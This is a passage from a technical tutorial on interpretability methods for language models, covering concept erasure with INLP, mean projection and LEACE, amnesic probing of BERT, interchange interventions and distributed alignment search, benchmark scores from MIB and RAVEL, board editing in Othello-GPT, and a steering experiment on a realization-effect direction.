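Here μ is the average activation, W rescales the activations so they vary equally in every direction, Q keeps only the directions that correlate with the labels, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula subtracts the part of the activation that varies with the labels.

A two-dimensional example shows how the methods differ. Suppose the first coordinate is 1 for plural nouns and −1 for singular ones, and the second is 1 for nouns that name people and −1 for nouns that name objects. Suppose 80% of plural nouns name people and 80% of singular nouns name objects.

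| Noun | Share | Original | After INLP | After mean projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural person | 40% | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (−0.18, 0.29) | (0, 0.4) |
| Plural object | 10% | (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (0.71, −1.18) | (0, −1.6) |
| Singular person | 10% | (−1, 1) | (0, 0) | (−0.71, 1.18) | (0, 1.6) |
| Singular object | 40% | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (0.18, −0.29) | (0, −0.4) |

INLP's first probe uses only the first coordinate, because it separates singular from plural perfectly. After INLP deletes that coordinate, the second still predicts grammatical number correctly 80% of the time, so the next probe uses it and INLP deletes it too. This removes all the remaining information, including the distinction between people and objects. The plural average is (1, 0.6) and the singular average is (−1, −0.6), so mean projection deletes the direction (1, 0.6). LEACE subtracts (1, 0.6) multiplied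 by the first coordinate. The mean squared change is 2 for INLP, 1.53 for mean projection and 1.36 for LEACE.

After LEACE, both groups average zero, and a logistic-regression probe would learn nothing about number. But the four kinds of noun still have four different values, so a nonlinear probe could recover number perfectly. Even the rule "positive means plural" would be right for 80% of nouns. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes more generally that a linear score can still rank examples informatively when the group averages are equal. "Erased" in this literature therefore means that a certain kind of probe can no longer recover the variable.

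### What amnesic probing found in BERT

Elazar and colleagues used INLP to edit BERT's last-layer activation for a word, just before the step that scores the vocabulary, and measured how often BERT still predicted the word. In their main experiment, BERT could see the word in its input, so the task was close to copying, and accuracy without an edit was 94%. They removed six properties: dependency labels (a word's grammatical relation to another word, such as subject or object), fine and coarse part-of-speech tags, named-entity labels such as person or place, and the starts and ends of phrases.

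Probe accuracy was a poor guide to how much removing a property harmed word prediction. Probes recovered phrase starts and ends with 85% and 83% accuracy, but removing that information slightly improved word prediction. Dependency labels had the lowest probe accuracy, 76%, but removing them did the most damage, reducing BERT's word-prediction accuracy to 7%. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and damage was within 0.09 of zero, with p = 0.87. (The paper prints the correlation as 8.5, which is impossible, but its results give the near-zero value reported here.) With only six properties, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant, so the phrase boundaries are stronger evidence than the correlation.

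For coarse part-of-speech tags, INLP removed 264 directions, which cut accuracy to 62%. Removing 264 random directions cut it only to 90%, so most of the loss came from INLP's choice of directions. For dependency labels, INLP removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, which cut accuracy to 7%. Removing 738 random directions cut it to 12%, so the choice of directions accounted for very little of the loss.

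In the restoration control, a vector of 32 numbers encoding the word's true label was appended to each edited activation, and the final layer was trained to use it. If the edit removed only the label, supplying it should restore the lost accuracy. Accuracy returned to 97% for coarse tags but only to 74% for dependency labels, which suggests that INLP had removed other useful information along with the dependency labels.

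A full recovery is harder to interpret than a failure, because the extra training can teach the network to use a label that it previously ignored. True labels also raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points when they were attached to unedited activations, which had no information missing. In a second experiment, BERT predicted hidden words with 57% accuracy before editing. Erasing coarse tags lowered this to 33%, and restoring them raised it to 66%, because the true tag of a hidden word is partly new information. A fairer target for restoration is the accuracy of an unedited network given the same labels and training.

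The pattern of errors gives some further support for the result on coarse tags. Accuracy on hidden conjunctions fell from 78% to 4% and on determiners from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. BERT replaced words like "and" and "of" with words like "rotate" and "say". Losing information about which part of speech belongs in the gap would explain this pattern better than general damage would.

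### Repeating the test with smaller edits

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment for three of the six properties and added the two newer erasers. Each cell in the table shows BERT's accuracy after removing the property, then after removing the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy with nothing removed was 94.1%.

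| Eraser | Dependency labels | Fine part-of-speech tags | Coarse part-of-speech tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, original study | 7.1 / 12.3 | 12.3 / 56.5 | 61.9 / 89.7 |
| INLP, repeated in 2025 | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

In the repeated INLP experiment, random deletion did more damage than removing the property, both for dependency labels and for fine tags. Under the procedure's rule, neither result is evidence that BERT uses the property.

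The size of the edits explains most of this. INLP needed 779 directions for dependency labels, more than the activation's 768 dimensions, which is possible because directions from different rounds can overlap. Removing them reduced the number of independent dimensions in the test data by 629. Random directions hardly ever overlap, so removing 779 of them almost certainly deletes the entire activation. The 4.7% that remains is presumably what BERT scores when its final step receives no information about the word. The original study reports the same 4.67% in its experiment with hidden words, where INLP and the random control each removed 820 directions for dependency labels.

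The control was therefore harsher than the edit it was supposed to match, so the comparison can't show that dependency labels are unused either. With this much of the activation removed, the INLP test is inconclusive. Researchers who use INLP should remove the same number of independent dimensions in the control as in the edit, and should distrust any result where performance under the random control is already near the floor.

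Mean projection and LEACE removed only 41, 45 and 12 directions for the three properties. Random edits of that size had almost no effect, while removing a property always had a clear effect. This supports the original conclusion that BERT uses grammatical information when predicting words, but the sizes of the effects changed. Removing dependency labels now lowers accuracy by 7 to 15 points instead of 87, and removing fine part-of-speech tags now does the most damage. Restoring the labels also worked better, bringing accuracy after mean projection or LEACE close to 97% for all three properties, compared with 87% for dependency labels after INLP. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report a single run on one model, but the gaps between property and random removal are large enough that this matters little for the main comparison.

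The choice of erasure method can also change where a property appears to matter. Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech tags from one layer of BERT at a time. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE had only mild effects up to layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, which are enough to capture the differences among the average representations of the 18 tags. INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left the tags partly recoverable.

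### When a drop is collateral damage

In the two-dimensional example, INLP destroyed the distinction between people and objects because it correlated with number. A network that used only that distinction would have failed after the edit, and a researcher would have wrongly concluded that it used number. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) showed that such damage can occur even in the first round. The paper proved that a probe trained to separate two groups by the widest possible margin can give weight to a correlated feature, even when the right feature alone would give perfect accuracy, because using both can widen the margin.

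Suppose such a probe learns the direction (0.8, 0.6) for number instead of (1, 0), and a plural noun for a person has the activation (1, 0.5). The activation's coordinate along the probe's direction is 1.1, so the projection subtracts (0.88, 0.66) and leaves (0.12, −0.16). The second coordinate has changed sign, so a classifier that ignores number and checks only whether that coordinate is positive now labels the noun as an object instead of a person.

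To find out whether this happens in trained networks, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers on data in which a concept never varied, so that they knew the classifiers did not use it. They then applied INLP using data in which the concept correlated with the task. In one test, the task was to detect whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". Accuracy fell to chance at every level of correlation they tried except zero. In a simpler artificial task, it fell to chance even with no correlation, because INLP eventually deleted everything. Stopping early didn't solve the problem. In one case, stopping when accuracy first dropped left a classifier that depended on the unwanted concept more than before the edit.

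The random control doesn't reveal this error, because random directions don't target the correlated feature. Restoration can also fail to reveal it, because if a network has lost the distinction between people and objects, a layer trained with the true number can still guess that distinction correctly 80% of the time. Kumar and colleagues recommend testing the eraser on a classifier known not to use the concept. A good eraser should have no effect on that classifier.

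Newer erasers reduce the damage but can't avoid all of it. Even LEACE moved the second coordinate in the example, because number would otherwise have remained linearly predictable from it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* discusses SPLINCE, a variant that also preserves the covariance between the activations and the task label. Belinkov describes a method by Feder and colleagues that trains the network to lose one property while using a second probe to preserve another, but this produces a different network. Where the researcher controls the data, the simplest remedy is to fit the eraser on sentences in which number and the suspected correlate are independent. In the example, the group averages would then differ only in the first coordinate, so both mean projection and LEACE would leave the second unchanged.

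### When nothing changes

Removing phrase boundaries from a layer of BERT did no damage, and Elazar and colleagues took this as evidence that BERT doesn't use them at that layer. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) tested this reasoning on a natural-language-inference task where they knew which variables ought to matter. The two sentences in each pair differ in one noun phrase. "She owns a dog" follows from "She owns a poodle", but "She doesn't own a poodle" follows from "She doesn't own a dog". The correct answer depends on how the two noun phrases are related and whether the context preserves or reverses the direction of inference.

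One study applied INLP to the last activation before the classification step in a version of the language model RoBERTa that scored 80% on the task. Removing either of two features, or both at once, changed the model's accuracy by less than half a point. Erasing the correct answer itself reduced a probe's accuracy for the answer from 78% to 41%, but reduced the model's accuracy by only 1.6 points.

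The classification step received only the edited activation and still gave the right answer 78% of the time, so the activation must still have contained the information, even though the probes failed to find it. The result therefore can't mean that the model doesn't use the answer. Rozanova and colleagues suspect that INLP removed too few of the many dimensions and that the rest held redundant copies. They discount nonlinear copies because the final classification layer is linear, but that argument works only if every step after the edit is linear.

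Erasing the answer also had little effect in three of the other four models, while in the fourth, accuracy fell by 16.5 points. In two of the three, both versions of BERT, probe accuracy hadn't fallen, so INLP had erased nothing and the test was uninformative. A report of no effect should therefore always include probe accuracy after erasure, preferably from a different kind of probe than the one that guided the edit.

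Rozanova and colleagues also tried the reverse edit, which they call mnestic probing. If P is the projection that deletes the probe's directions, I − P deletes everything else:

a_kept = (I − P)a.

To test whether the probed directions are sufficient for the task, the researchers restored them in the order that INLP had found them and measured accuracy at each step. Accuracy rose sharply and early with directions for the correct answer or for both features combined. Directions for the relation between the noun phrases did nearly as well. Directions for the type of context raised accuracy only slightly faster than arbitrary directions did, so the test gave no clear evidence that the model used them.

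Restoring enough directions will always recover accuracy, so only the speed of recovery is informative, and it must be compared with the speed for random directions. Restoring as few as three random directions sometimes matched the full activation and sometimes did far worse, so a single random draw is not an adequate control. The probed directions may also carry information correlated with the probed feature, as they can in ordinary amnesic probing.

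Even a complete erasure at one site may leave the behaviour intact because the information is available elsewhere. Hao and Linzen's edit of the subject had no effect when another verb in the sentence also revealed the subject's grammatical number. Later layers can also rebuild what the edit removed. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part-of-speech tags from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on the following layers lost 6 to 13 points, compared with 17 to 46 after erasures in the upper layers.

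In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found a related kind of compensation in language models recalling facts. When they ablated one attention layer, another layer's contribution changed to make up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a method that disables random parts of a network during training and could teach it to cope with missing parts. Removing a layer can therefore have little measured effect even if the layer matters in an ordinary run.

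One response is to erase the variable at every layer, which Belrose and colleagues call concept scrubbing. They fit LEACE at the first layer, pass the edited activations to the next layer, fit it again there, and continue to the end. They work in this order because each edit changes the activations that later layers produce. They scrubbed part-of-speech information from seven language models and measured prediction error in bits per byte of text. For LLaMA 7B, error rose from 0.69 to 1.73, while erasing random subspaces left it at 0.69. For the 12-billion-parameter version of Pythia, it rose from 0.62 to 3.20, compared with 0.63 for random erasure.

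This is strong evidence that the models rely on something in the erased directions. But a model that ignored context and predicted words from their frequencies alone would have an error of only 2.66 on Pythia's data. Scrubbed Pythia's error was higher, so it was making confident mistakes as well as missing information. Erasing a variable everywhere prevents the network from getting it by another route, but it also disturbs the network much more than erasing it in one place.

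### Choosing a replacement value

An ablation always leaves some value behind, even if that value is zero. Suppose a component's output along one direction is 7 for singular subjects and 3 for plural ones, with equal numbers of each. Zero ablation sets it to 0, which is even further from 7 than the plural value is, so an edit meant to remove grammatical number might push the model towards plural verbs. Mean ablation sets it to 5, which favours neither singular nor plural but occurs for no real subject. Resampled ablation copies the value from a randomly chosen sentence, so the component still outputs 7 or 3, but its output no longer depends on whether the subject is singular or plural.

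| Ablation | Suitable when | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero is an ordinary value that means "absent", as for a sparse-autoencoder feature that is usually off | Later layers may depend on a constant, nonzero contribution |
| Mean | The question is how much the component's variation between inputs matters | The average may fall between groups, where no real activation lies |
| Resampled | The variable has distinct values and the average would be unnatural | The inserted value may conflict with the rest of the activation |

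LEACE works like mean ablation along the directions it removes, because it leaves the average activation unchanged. A bare projection sets the coordinates along those directions to zero, whatever their averages. Belrose and colleagues also scrubbed their models with spectral attribute removal, which lacks this correction and doesn't adjust for correlations between features. It raised error more than LEACE did in all seven models. LLaMA 7B's error rose to 3.24, compared with 1.73 under LEACE. The comparison doesn't show how much each difference between the methods contributed, but it does show that a study using only spectral attribute removal would have overestimated how much the models rely on part of speech.

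For mean and resampled ablation, the researcher must also choose which sentences to use. Averaging over all sentences removes everything that the component tracks, including sentence length and structure, while averaging over sentences with the same template removes only what varies within that template. For resampling, the replacement should come from a sentence that resembles the original in everything except the variable under test. Half of the replacements in the example will carry the correct number by chance, so the researcher should draw many and report matching and mismatching draws separately.

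## Predicting what a swapped representation should do

Replacing a representation with a different value is a stricter test than deleting it. The researcher first works out which output the network should give after the replacement if the site holds the variable in question. The researcher then makes the replacement and checks whether the network produces this output, called the counterfactual target.

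Suppose a language model answers 91 when asked to add 27 and 64, and a researcher thinks the activation at some site holds the carry, the 1 that passes from the ones column to the tens column. If an edit there changes the answer to 37, the site affects the answer, but hundreds of other sites might too. If the researcher predicts that replacing the carry of 1 with a carry of 0 will change the answer to 81, and it does, then damage to the model's computation is a poor explanation for the change, because damage could have produced more than a hundred other wrong answers.

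This advantage shrinks when few outputs are possible. If a model chooses only between "is" and "are", any change in its answer will be the predicted one, so a single success is weak evidence. The evidence then has to come from many sentences, as it did when Hao and Linzen reversed grammatical number in BERT.

### Six predictions for one swap

An interchange intervention uses two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher runs the network on the source and saves its activation at the site, then runs the network on the base, inserts the saved activation or the part of it under test, and lets the later layers compute as usual. Resampled ablation follows the same steps with a random source, but in an interchange intervention the researcher chooses the source for the value it will supply.

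*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the base 27 + 64 = 91 and the source 18 + 11 = 29. In the base, 7 + 4 = 11, so the ones digit is 1, the carry is 1, and the tens digit is 2 + 6 + 1 = 9. In the source, 8 + 1 = 9, so the carry is 0. If the site holds only the carry, the swap should change the base's carry to 0. The tens digit would then be 2 + 6 + 0 = 8 and the ones digit would stay 1, giving 81.

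If the site instead holds the whole sum of the ones digits, the swap replaces 11 with 9. That changes both the carry and the final ones digit, so the answer should be 89. The first column of the table gives the predictions for this pair, and the other columns show how different pairs would have worked in this test.

| What the site holds | 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 | 11 + 71 into 17 + 75 | 35 + 28 into 27 + 64 | 38 + 53 into 27 + 64 |
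|---|---|---|---|---|
| The carry | 81 | 82 | 91 | 91 |
| The sum of the ones digits | 89 | 82 | 93 | 91 |
| The final ones digit | 99 | 92 | 93 | 91 |
| The final tens digit | 21 | 82 | 61 | 91 |
| The whole answer | 29 | 82 | 63 | 91 |
| Nothing the model uses | 91 | 92 | 91 | 91 |

The six hypotheses predict different answers for the first pair, so if the model produces one of those answers, the other five hypotheses fail on that pair. The second pair is much less useful. It comes from *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. The base answer is 92 and the source answer is 82, but the base would also give 82 without its carry. An answer of 82 could therefore mean that the swap moved the carry, the sum of the ones digits, the final tens digit or the whole answer.

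In the last two pairs, the base and the source both have a carry of 1, so swapping the carry should change nothing. Swapping an inert site should also change nothing, so no number of such pairs can show that a site holds the carry. The third pair could still reveal that the site also holds something else, such as a ones digit. The fourth cannot distinguish between any of the hypotheses, because the source and the base have the same answer and intermediate values.

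Each pair is also worth running in reverse. With 18 + 11 as the base and 27 + 64 as the source, the carry hypothesis predicts 39. An edit that lowers every answer by ten would pass the original test but fail the reversed one.

### Interchange-intervention accuracy

To score many pairs at once, the researcher writes the hypothesis as an algorithm A with a variable V, such as the carry. For a base b and a source s, the counterfactual target is A(b; V ← V(s)), the algorithm's answer to b when V has the value it takes on s. Let Π be the part of the network's activation that supposedly stores V. The network's answer after the swap is then N(b; Π ← Π(s)). Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of n pairs on which the two agree:

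IIA = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[N(bᵢ; Π ← Π(sᵢ)) = A(bᵢ; V ← V(sᵢ))],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise.

An algorithm can match all of a network's ordinary answers and still fail this test, because many algorithms add correctly without computing a carry. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) holds that a system implements an algorithm only if the two match under interventions as well as in ordinary operation. IIA measures how closely a network meets this stricter requirement on a particular set of pairs.

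Mueller and colleagues discard a pair if the model gets the base or the source wrong without any edit. If a model already answers 90 to 27 + 64, we learn little about the carry when it fails to answer 81 after the swap. But the filter also limits any finding to problems the model can solve. Llama-3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, solved 96% of the benchmark's additions, while Google's smaller Gemma-2 2B solved 65%, so a paper should report how many pairs the filter removed.

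### Learning which part to swap

Copying a whole activation usually transfers too much, since one vector may hold the carry, both digits and other information. Copying selected neurons, the individual coordinates of the vector, works only if the network stores the variable in dedicated coordinates. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to remove that restriction.

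DAS learns a rotation of the activation, which describes the same vector along new perpendicular axes. The researcher chooses a number k, takes the source's values along the first k new axes, keeps the base's values along all the others, and rotates back. If u₁ to uₖ are the chosen axes, the edited activation is

ã = a_base + Σⱼ uⱼ(uⱼ · (a_source − a_base)).

The axes start out random. For each training pair, the researcher makes the swap, runs the rest of the network, and compares its output with the counterfactual target. Gradient descent then adjusts the axes to make the target more probable, while the network's weights stay fixed.

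Geiger and colleagues explain the need for rotation with a tiny network that computes "x₁ and x₂", where each input is 0 or 1. Its two neurons are approximately

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and it answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. Take (0, 1) as the base, with activation (−0.34, 0.94), and (1, 1) as the source, with activation (0.60, 1.28). Swapping the first input should turn the base into (1, 1) and change the answer to "true". But copying only h₁ from the source gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays "false". The difference between the two activations is (0.94, 0.34). If DAS learns that direction as its axis, the swap moves the base's activation to (0.60, 1.28). The total is then 1.88, and the answer is "true". A researcher who tested single neurons would have wrongly concluded that this network has no separate representation of its first input.

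In the paper's main experiments, DAS reached an IIA of 100% on two tasks. One network received two pairs of items and judged whether the items matched in both pairs or in neither. DAS found a separate representation of each comparison. The other network, a pretrained language model, decided whether one sentence followed from another when they differed in a single word, as with "dog" and "mammal". The apparent representation of the relation between the words turned out to be two representations, one of each word. Swapping both words also swaps their relation, so both hypotheses predicted the same outputs. Even a perfect IIA therefore favours a hypothesis only over alternatives that predict different outputs for the input pairs tested.

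The choice of k also affects the test. Mueller and colleagues gave DAS 16 dimensions for the carry, but half of the activation's dimensions for the letter of a multiple-choice answer. A larger subspace can hold more information unrelated to the variable. Because DAS trains on the counterfactual targets, a high score on its training pairs is expected, so the evidence has to come from pairs not used in training.

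### Pairs that should change and pairs that should not

A good test set contains some pairs with equal carries, because an edit to the carry should leave those answers alone. Such pairs also create a scoring trap. If 60% of pairs require no change, an intervention that does nothing gets all of them right and scores 60%. The overall score is

IIA = 0.6 × (accuracy on label-preserving pairs) + 0.4 × (accuracy on label-changing pairs).

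An edit that produces the right new answer on 75% of the label-changing pairs but makes the answer wrong on half of the others also scores 60%. Overall IIA therefore can't distinguish an intervention with no effect from one that has a strong effect but also does a lot of damage. Researchers should report accuracy separately for the two kinds of pairs, along with the share of each kind.

In the benchmark's addition data, the mix of pairs strongly affects the score. Half of the pairs have random sources, and about half of those require no change in the answer. Mueller and colleagues designed the other half to isolate the carry, and in those pairs the answer always has to change. An inert site would therefore score about 25% overall. If the designed pairs all resemble 17 + 75 and 11 + 71, a site that held only the final tens digit would pass them all and score slightly over 50% overall. Without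 these two reference values, a reader might take an IIA of 50% as evidence that a site partly encodes the carry.

### Side effects and new inputs

A swap can produce the predicted answer and also change things it should have left alone. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark to measure this. The benchmark covers five types of entity, one of which is cities. Each of its 3,552 cities has several attributes, such as country, continent and language. In one test, the model has to give the continent of Paris in response to the base prompt, and the source is a sentence about Tokyo. Swapping the representation of the continent should change the answer from "Europe" to "Asia". The same swap should leave the answer as "French" when the model completes "People in Paris speak".

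Huang and colleagues compute two scores for each attribute. The cause score is the share of prompts about the attribute whose answer changes to the source's value. The isolation score is the share of prompts about other attributes whose answer stays at the base's value, averaged over those attributes. The benchmark then takes the mean of the two:

disentangle score = ½(cause + isolation).

An edit that does nothing has a cause score of 0% and an isolation score of 100%, and an edit that turns Paris into Tokyo in every respect has the reverse. Both average to a disentangle score of 50%, so a score of 64% is much closer to failure than it looks, and the cause and isolation scores are worth reporting separately. Huang and colleagues also extended DAS to train on both requirements at once, and this version did best of the methods they compared on the language model Llama 2 7B.

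Some additional changes are expected consequences of the edit, not side effects. A city's country determines its continent, so if a model derives the continent from the country, replacing France with Japan should also change "Europe" to "Asia". If the model stores the two facts separately, the continent should stay the same. The researcher has to decide which of these is part of the hypothesis and use it to set the target answer for every question. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some attributes may be inseparable in a given model, in which case no edit could reach 100% on both scores.

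The swap should also work on inputs unlike those used to find the representation. RAVEL tests this with two splits, one that holds out a quarter of the entities for the final test and one that holds out a quarter of the prompt templates. As with probes, new entities expose memorisation and new templates expose a dependence on wording. Some of the source inputs are ordinary Wikipedia sentences that mention a city without asking about it. If a swap from such a sentence changes the continent in the model's answer, it can't have worked by copying an answer the model was already computing. For the carry, a researcher might train on "What is the sum of 27 and 64?" and test on other number pairs in wordings such as "27 plus 64 equals".

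### Choosing what to measure

IIA counts only whether the model's answer matches the target. That suits addition, which has one correct answer, but it doesn't register an edit that moves the model most of the way toward the target without changing its answer to match. Many researchers therefore use the logit difference. A logit is the score a model gives each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) before converting the scores to probabilities. For the carry example, the logit difference is the score of 81 minus the score of 91.

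The logit difference can improve for the wrong reason. Suppose an edit changes the score of the original answer, 91, from 12 to 8, the score of the target, 81, from 6 to 7.5, and the score of 37 from 3 to 9. The difference between 81 and 91 rises from −6 to −0.5. If these were the only candidates, the probability of 81 would also rise, from 0.2% to 14%. But the model now answers 37, and most of the improvement in the difference came from weakening the original answer, which ordinary damage to the model might also do.

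Another weakness of probability as a measure of partial effects is that it barely changes while an answer's score is well below the highest score. If the score for the answer 81 had risen from 6 to 9 with the others unchanged, its probability would still be only about 5%. It is sensible to treat the share of predicted answers as the main result and use the logit difference to describe partial effects.

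Some tasks need other measures. Many singular verbs could follow "The key next to the counter", so Sutter and colleagues measure how far an edit shifts the odds from the original kind of verb to the predicted one. Mueller and colleagues test a task in which a model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". They use their hypothesis to predict the size of the logit difference between the two names after each swap, and score an edit by the mean squared error between the predicted and actual differences. DAS had errors of 2.20 and 2.08 for the two variables they tested, compared with 2.45 and 2.82 for swapping the full outputs of the relevant model components.

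Generated text is closest to the behaviour people care about, but an edit can disrupt its format as well as its content. The researcher also has to score enough tokens. Gemma-2 writes numbers one digit at a time, so scoring only the first token would not distinguish 81 from 89, 91 from 99, or 21 from 29. The chosen pair would then separate the hypotheses into only three groups.

### Results from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

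Mueller and colleagues tried swapping the whole activation, a trained selection of individual neurons, a trained selection of sparse-autoencoder features, and the part found by DAS. The table gives IIA for Llama-3.1 8B at the best layer for each method. The last column shows the better of two methods from a later competition, which Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*.

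| Variable | Whole activation | Autoencoder features | Neurons | DAS | Later method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry in addition | 45 | 55 | 58 | 65 | 65 |
| Position of the right choice | 68 | 65 | 73 | 91 | 94 |
| Letter of the right choice | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| City's continent | 62 | 72 | 80 | 83 | 89 |
| City's country | 53 | 57 | 59 | 64 | 79 |
| City's language | 57 | 57 | 64 | 70 | 79 |

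The perfect scores for the letter are the least informative in the table, because the activation at the last layer and last position determines the next token. Copying all of it from the source must therefore reproduce the source's answer. Averaged over layers, DAS scored 94% and copying the whole activation scored 77%. This gap is better evidence that DAS can separate the letter from other information in earlier layers.

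The position result is more impressive because the benchmark includes pairs that distinguish a choice's position from its letter. Suppose the correct answer is the fourth choice, labelled D, in the base and the second choice, labelled Q, in the source. After the swap, the model should answer B, the letter of the base's second choice, if the site holds the position, or Q if it holds the letter. DAS reached 91% for position in Llama and 93% in Gemma-2, though on a test set of only about 50 questions.

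The baseline for the city scores is about 50%, since half of the prompts ask about the attribute that the swap should change and half ask about another. By that standard, DAS isolated the continent fairly well but the country only weakly. Autoencoder features did no better than neurons on any of these variables. This is disappointing for a method often used to find interpretable units, though the autoencoders learned without labels, while DAS built its axes for each variable.

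The results for the carry show why the design of the pairs matters. Swaps at the last token in Llama's middle layers appeared to succeed on pairs designed to isolate the carry, but failed completely on random pairs. The final tens digit changed together with the carry in every designed pair, so Mueller and colleagues concluded that the site probably represented the tens digit. The model may have no carry variable, or may store one in a form that a rotation cannot isolate. In Gemma-2, no method scored above 44% for the carry, a score they describe as chance.

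The two competition entries, both from one team, added a nonlinear function to DAS during training. They raised the score for a city's country by 15 points but left the score for the carry at 65%. Arad and colleagues warn that a very flexible method may find variables that the model doesn't contain, much as a powerful probe can memorise labels. Sutter and colleagues used a slightly more flexible map to control the carry in Llama, but it worked only by a route they judged spurious.

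### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A legal move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model saw only lists of moves such as "E3", not the board or the rules. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before.

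Li and colleagues then trained probes to recover whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes had error rates above 20% at every layer. Nonlinear probes had an error rate of 1.7% at the seventh layer, compared with 26.2% on an untrained network. Training had therefore made the board recoverable with a nonlinear probe.

To find out whether the model used the board, they changed the colour of one disc in the model's apparent board state. They adjusted the activation a by gradient descent,

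a ← a − α ∂L/∂a,

where L measures how far the probe's reading is from the desired board and α is the step size. They edited the last position at a chosen layer and then again at every later layer, because attention would otherwise bring back information about the original board.

The rules of Othello determine what the model should predict if it uses the edited board. Changing one disc makes some moves legal and others illegal, and a program can list exactly which. Li and colleagues counted the errors in the model's predictions after the edit, using the legal moves on the edited board as the correct answers. As a baseline, they scored the model's original predictions against the same board. The baseline matters because most moves have the same legality on both boards, so a model unaffected by the edit would still get most of them right. The predictions changed to fit the edited board, which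 is good evidence that the model uses something closely tied to the board state when it predicts moves.

This experiment is strong partly because the search for the edit never used the legal moves. Gradient descent changed the activation until the probe decoded the new board, without rewarding correct predictions. DAS, in contrast, trains on the outputs it later has to produce. The weakness is that the edited activation did not come from a run on a real game, so the model may never produce it.

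Later work found a simpler description of the same representation. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) recounts, Nanda and colleagues showed in 2023 that Othello-GPT represents each disc as belonging to the current player or the opponent, and that a simple linear edit can change its predictions. A black disc is the current player's on one turn and the opponent's on the next, so a linear probe for "black" has to reverse its reading with every move. Whether a move is legal depends only on which discs belong to which player. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes for this variable succeed even in a one-layer version of the model. The original linear probes failed because they were trained to detect the wrong variable, color instead of ownership. It is worth checking for this mistake before concluding that a network represents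 something nonlinearly.

### A readable signal that did not steer risk choices

People who have lost money often take more risk while the loss is only on paper and less once they have settled it. Economists call this the realization effect. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) looked for it in language models. They wrote matched prompts that described the same outcome as either open or settled and ran them through Gemma 3 4B. Using 756 training pairs, they subtracted the average layer 18 activation for open outcomes from the average for settled ones.

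This direction separated the two conditions on new prompts. The settled version had the higher value along the direction in 91.1% of 756 validation pairs. It did so in 80.6% of 324 pairs that asked for a risky choice, and in 92.9% of 28 pairs that another language model wrote. By the usual standard for a probe, the model represented whether the outcome was settled.

Walsh and Barkett then added multiples of the direction to the activation at the last token while the model chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level between 1 and 5. If the signal controlled these choices, pushing towards "settled" and pushing towards "open" should have had opposite effects.

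| Amount added (positive means "settled") | Mean change in wager (francs) | Mean change in risk level |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | +11.80 | +0.094 |
| +50 | +7.24 | +0.013 |
| +75 | +8.21 | −0.025 |
| +100 | +15.24 | −0.050 |
| +150 | +12.80 | −0.080 |

The mean wager rose slightly at both negative and positive settings, and the median change was zero in every case. The risk level moved in opposite directions at −50 and at the larger positive settings, but by less than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these changes, so some of them may be noise.

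The edits also disrupted the answers' format. Of the 648 prompts, only 473 to 483 gave usable answers both with and without the edit. At −50, about a third of the responses did not contain exactly two numbers, and the failure rate depended heavily on which language model had written the prompt. Walsh and Barkett repeated the analysis on the well-formed answers and again found small mean changes and zero medians. That check is sensible, but it can't show how the edit would have affected the choices that the model failed to express properly.

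This experiment shows that a direction can be readable without being useful for controlling the model, but it is weaker evidence that the model ignores the information. The edit barely changed how the model judged the variable itself. When Walsh and Barkett asked the model to label each outcome as "realized" or "paper", adding 100 raised the share of "realized" answers from 14.0% to only 19.8%, and subtracting 100 lowered it to 12.0%. That check also used a slightly different direction and accidentally repeated the instructions in some prompts. Walsh and Barkett argue that if the edit were merely weak, adding and subtracting would still have had opposite effects. But an edit too weak to matter could easily produce the same small, inconsistent changes.

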